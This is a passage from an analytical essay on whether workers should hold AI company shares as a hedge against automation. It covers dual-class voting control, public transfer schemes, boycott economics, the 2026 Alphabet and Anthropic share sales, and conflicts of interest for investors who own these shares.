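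A claim can also fail because it was never valid. OpenAI warned in 2025 that sales of interests in its shares that evaded its transfer rules would "not be recognized" and that the interests would have no economic value (Ha, 2025, *OpenAI warns against SPVs and other ‘unauthorized’ investments*). This is a reason to avoid informal routes into private AI companies, but it doesn't cast doubt on listed shares bought through an ordinary broker.

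### Shares without control

Public shareholders in Anthropic own part of the company but cannot control it. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the majority of the board, which a trust elects. Public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, according to the filing quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Neither the founders' special share nor the trust's carries any right to profits.

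The founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven hold roughly a tenth of the company together. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them together with about 2% of the company and the same 50.1% of the vote. They lose that vote only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power to elect most of the board has no end date.

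SpaceX is a less extreme case. Elon Musk is entitled to about 42% of its profits but controls more than 80% of the votes, according to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026).

So far, weak voting rights don't seem to have hurt investors in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Shares in companies with more than one share class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares in single-class companies lagged by 2.4 points. Even with one vote per share, the worker with $60,000 in AI shares would have had no real influence.

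But those founders usually owned large stakes themselves and often needed to raise more money, so they had good reasons to treat investors well. A company that AI had made enormously profitable might never need outside investors again. If Anthropic's board chose to spend the profits on more data centres or charity instead of dividends, public shareholders could not vote it out. They could sell their shares, but buyers who expected to receive nothing would pay less.

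### What public payments would do to the hedge

The worker would have less need for the hedge if the government shared out the gains from AI. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare the main proposals by how much control each gives citizens over capital:

- With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence companies only through the laws they vote for.
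- With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns shares and pays out the dividends. It can vote as a shareholder, and it still receives its dividends if a company moves abroad.
- With universal basic capital, each citizen gets shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- In an extreme version of universal basic capital, citizens could also physically switch off some of the machines they own, much as workers now withdraw their labour by going on strike.

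Trammell and Ho also discuss free public services, which would cover needs such as food and housing. Any of these would make an extra dollar less valuable to someone who has lost her job. Basic capital would also give her some of the hedge for free, though limits on selling could stop her from using it to pay an urgent bill. If the government funded the scheme by taxing AI profits, her own AI shares would pay less in the same futures where she needed the hedge less.

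Chen models this trade-off. In the baseline, the singularity cuts the household's consumption by 25%. Suppose the household starts with 70% of all consumption, and after the singularity the government taxes the AI owners' consumption and gives the household the proceeds. With a middling assumption about waste, Chen's equations imply that a 20% tax would return the household's consumption to its starting level, even though a tenth of the money is lost. A dollar after the singularity would then be worth about $1 to the household instead of $3.16, so the household would have little reason to pay extra for AI shares.

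Chen also considers a much larger event, in which the economy grows tenfold but the household's consumption halves. Without transfers, the household values AI shares so highly that the model has no finite price for them. With transfers funded by a 30% tax, the household consumes 3.5 times as much as before, even if more than a quarter of the money is wasted. A rich enough society could protect workers even with a badly run scheme. But this assumes that the government acts, and the hedge is most useful to people who doubt that it will.

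Raising the money might be difficult. Trammell and Patel want a tax on capital that rises with wealth, and they want it to be global because owners could otherwise move robot factories to countries with lower taxes. Albrecht answers that even a global tax could hurt workers while wages still matter. If savers insist on earning 5% after tax, a 50% tax means investments have to earn 10% before tax. Businesses then build fewer machines, so the remaining workers produce and earn less. Someone who already owned AI shares when an unexpected tax was introduced would still lose money, because the machines already exist and the government can tax what they earn.

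A public income might also not last. Some people fear that governments and companies will stop supporting workers once they no longer need them. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic, since every developed country already supports many people whose work it doesn't depend on, especially the elderly. Shares could still be useful if the payments stopped. A government that stopped supporting the unemployed might still enforce property rights because its richest citizens wanted it to, and this could also protect workers who owned the same shares.

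## Whether buying AI shares does harm or biases judgement

A worker who expects AI shares to pay out might still wonder whether she should own them. People who fear advanced AI raise two objections. The first is that buying the shares speeds up dangerous AI by helping the companies that build it. The second is that owning the shares makes people want those companies to succeed, which biases their judgement of AI risks and laws.

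### Where the buyer's money goes

When a company issues a new share, it receives the money and can spend it on chips. But almost all everyday trading on stock exchanges is in existing shares, where the money goes to the investor who sells and the company gets none of it.

Buying an existing share can still help the company slightly by pushing up the price. A company that wants to raise $10 billion has to issue 100 million shares at $100 each, but only about 91 million at $110, so its current owners give up less of the business. A higher price also means the company needs fewer shares to buy another firm or pay its staff. The effect on pay could matter most, since one participant in the 2023 LessWrong dialogue noted that many big technology companies give employees new shares worth several percent of the company every year.

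### Mowshowitz's rule and the replies to it

In March 2023, Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, answered readers who asked whether to invest in AI companies: "Not if the company could plausibly be funding constrained." He thought investment would give such a company more money and ambition, and so speed up AI. He made an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, because they had so much cash that their share prices barely affected their funding. He excluded Facebook from this exception without giving a reason.

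He held the same view in the dialogue later that year. He said that investing in OpenAI or Anthropic raised ethical concerns, but that Microsoft and Google had "infinite war chests" and Nvidia was limited by how fast it could expand. He thought a small buyer could also ignore the effect on staff pay.

Eden distinguished funding a reckless start-up from owning an index fund, which favours no particular company. Kreutter's advice depended on the investor's wealth. He wanted AI companies to face a higher cost of capital, meaning the return they must offer investors to raise money, and he encouraged billionaires to take this into account. But he said a 28-year-old technology worker should "do what you must to protect yourself".

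### How much a boycott could cost a company

A simple model gives a sense of the scale. If some investors refuse to own AI companies, everyone else has to hold more of those shares than they otherwise would, and they demand a higher return for the added risk. Suppose AI companies make up a fifth of the market, and investors expect to earn 5% a year more from shares than from safe assets. Keep the earlier figures for volatility (15% for the market and 30% for AI shares) and for the correlation between AI shares and the rest (0.8). If a fraction *d* of all invested money joins the boycott, the return that AI companies must offer rises by

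1.44 × *d* ÷ (1 − *d*) percentage points.

The 1.44 comes from (0.05 ÷ 0.15²) × 0.30² × 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²), written as a percentage. If 2% of invested money joins, the rise is about 0.03 percentage points, which costs a company $29 million a year on every $100 billion it raises. If half joins, the rise is 1.44 points, or $1.44 billion a year on the same amount, and some data centres might no longer be worth building.

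One saver's choice barely changes what an AI company pays to raise money. If investors own $100 trillion of shares in total, the worker who moves $60,000 into AI shares saves a company raising $100 billion about $8 a year. A billionaire who moves $1 billion saves it about $135,000. Kreutter's advice to billionaires therefore matters little for giant listed companies. It applies better to start-ups, where one rich investor may supply most of the money.

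Even with start-ups, another investor might have provided the money. Jaan Tallinn, a philanthropist who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, argues that its founders could easily have raised the same amount elsewhere.

In the model, prices respond smoothly to demand, an assumption that EA Forum users have disputed. One argued that fund managers with trillions of dollars trade whenever a price differs from what they think a share is worth, so a charity's purchase has no lasting effect. Another pointed out that small investors did move the prices of GameStop and AMC, although both were small companies.

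Data on past boycotts is inconclusive. If avoiding a company raises the return it must offer, investors who avoid badly rated companies should earn less. *ESG investments* (2020) describes this argument, compares portfolios chosen by environmental, social and governance ratings, and finds no clear pattern in their returns across regions. This is weak evidence against an effect, because a boycott first lowers share prices and only later raises returns, so these effects could cancel out over a few years.

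### Cash-rich companies in 2026

Mowshowitz's exception is now harder to defend for Google. In June 2026, its parent company, Alphabet (2026), announced an $84.75 billion share sale to pay for AI infrastructure. That is almost half of the $180 billion to $190 billion it then planned to spend that year on data centres and other long-term assets. In October, The Next Web reported that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more than their businesses brought in.

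The sale includes a $40 billion programme under which Alphabet can sell new shares directly into the open market from the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026). While the programme runs, someone who buys Alphabet shares through an ordinary broker can't tell whether they are buying new shares from the company or existing ones from another investor.

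Still, a company can sell shares without being short of funds. The Next Web's *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (2026) argues that Alphabet didn't need the money and sold shares because it expected the investment to pay off. Alphabet had revenue of $109.9 billion in the first quarter, so it could probably borrow more if its share price fell. It no longer has "infinite war chests", but a somewhat lower share price would probably slow its building only a little. Mowshowitz gave no reason for leaving Meta out of the exception, but its negative cash flow is now one.

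Borrowing makes AI companies' share prices less important, but savers who want to avoid funding AI may still fund it through bonds. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Anyone who buys a newly issued bond lends the company new money. A worker who sold her AI shares on principle and put the proceeds in a corporate bond fund might finance data centres more directly than before.

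### The Anthropic share sale

Anthropic fits the rule much better. It filed to go public on 26 October 2026, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November and completed the sale the next day. Anthropic (2026) reports that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. About 98% were new shares, which raised $91.6 billion for the company before fees. Existing owners sold the rest and received roughly $2 billion.

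Seven technology companies also bought $26 billion of new shares privately, which took the new money to about $117.6 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). It raised about seven times that amount from investors, six months after raising $65 billion privately, so it plausibly depends on them to grow as fast as it wants. Google and Microsoft, two of the companies Mowshowitz exempted, were among the private buyers, so they were funding a laboratory he had worried about.

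Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for small investors, according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026). Anyone who bought new shares at $83 gave Anthropic money. Trading then opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and people who bought at that price paid another investor, or perhaps an Anthropic employee. Mowshowitz's rule counts against both purchases because it depends on the company's finances, not on who sells the share. Someone who objects only to giving Anthropic money could accept buying shares after trading opened.

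If the worker had put $60,000 into the offering, she would have supplied about one two-millionth of the new money. The jump in price suggests that someone else would have bought her shares at $83 if she hadn't. But small investors together could have bought up to about $19 billion of shares, so a boycott by all of them might have mattered.

Savers may also end up owning Anthropic without deciding to, because index funds and American workplace pension plans could come to hold its shares (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*). Owners of broad funds already have an indirect stake, since Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14%.

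### Whether owners start to want AI companies to win

Owning AI shares could bias someone's judgement whether or not the purchase helps anyone. Habryka said in the dialogue that he had been trying to persuade friends at AGI companies to get rid of their equity, because holding that much of it seriously interfered with clear thinking. He expected a large position in Google or Nvidia to have a similar effect, and a more diversified portfolio to have a weaker one. Many people he knew were campaigning for government action that could hurt their own returns, so he thought even broad holdings might bias them.

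Mowshowitz wasn't worried about his own shares, which were "at best a small hedge" against much larger things he had at stake, but he accepted that someone with a lot of private OpenAI stock could have a problem.

This reply is convincing for an ordinary worker. In state A of the worked example, she ends up about $620,000 worse off even with the tilt, so she has a strong financial reason to want automation to slow down. Without the shares, that reason would be even stronger and could bias her against automation. The hedge brings her closer to neutral, although she may give the shares too much weight because she can check their price every day but can't look up the value of her future wages.

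One EA Forum user urged donors to AI safety work to divest from AI companies, comparing them to climate donors who own oil companies. Another suggested holding the shares in a charitable fund, so that the donor couldn't profit personally. The first user replied that this wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, because a donor who hopes to give away a billion dollars still wants AI companies to succeed and may hesitate to support stopping them.

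The main defence of these donors is mission hedging, which means investing so as to have more to give when the problem they work on gets worse. Tallinn says he invests in AI and spends the proceeds on AI safety, partly because his donations are more useful if AI advances quickly. He admits that seeming to approve of Anthropic made him hesitate. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in the company because he didn't want to seem to approve of it or become biased in its favour.

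Another forum user estimated the cost of divesting. If AI companies grew from 5% of an index to 50%, their shares would do ten times as well as the index, so a donor who held only the index would miss 90% of the possible gains. But if AI companies already make up 40% of the index, their shares as a group can do at most 2.5 times as well, even if they grow to 100% of it. So a donor now gives up much less by switching to an index fund than the user estimated.

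Forum users also disagreed about whether an index fund is neutral. The user who called for divestment accepted index funds, since avoiding every AI company would mean withdrawing from much of the economy. A critic replied that such funds still profit from AI, and that a neutral investor would leave out technology shares or bet against them. By that standard, the worker with $200,000 in an index fund isn't neutral. If AI companies make up 40% of the fund and a new law halves their share prices, she loses $40,000. But the law might also protect her wages, which are worth much more, and her opinion of it affects few other people.

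A policy advocate has more reason to be careful. If half of her $200,000 is in AI shares and half in the same index fund, the law would cost her $70,000, and she may be advising legislators on whether to pass it. Disclosing the shares would let them and others take her interest into account, but the shares could still influence her. If her job is fairly safe from AI, she also needs the hedge less than most workers, so she would lose little protection by going back to the index fund.

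An employee of an AI laboratory can have far more at stake. With $2 million in her employer's stock and $100,000 elsewhere, she would lose $1 million if the law halved the price of that stock. Her shares are also a weak hedge, because her salary and her stock both depend on the company doing well. The shares would protect her only if the company prospered by automating her job.

Dina reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. An employee with those holdings who did so would still have 86% of her wealth in the company, before tax. Selling everything would remove more of the conflict, but Habryka thinks the social environment at an AGI company distorts people's thinking more than the equity does.
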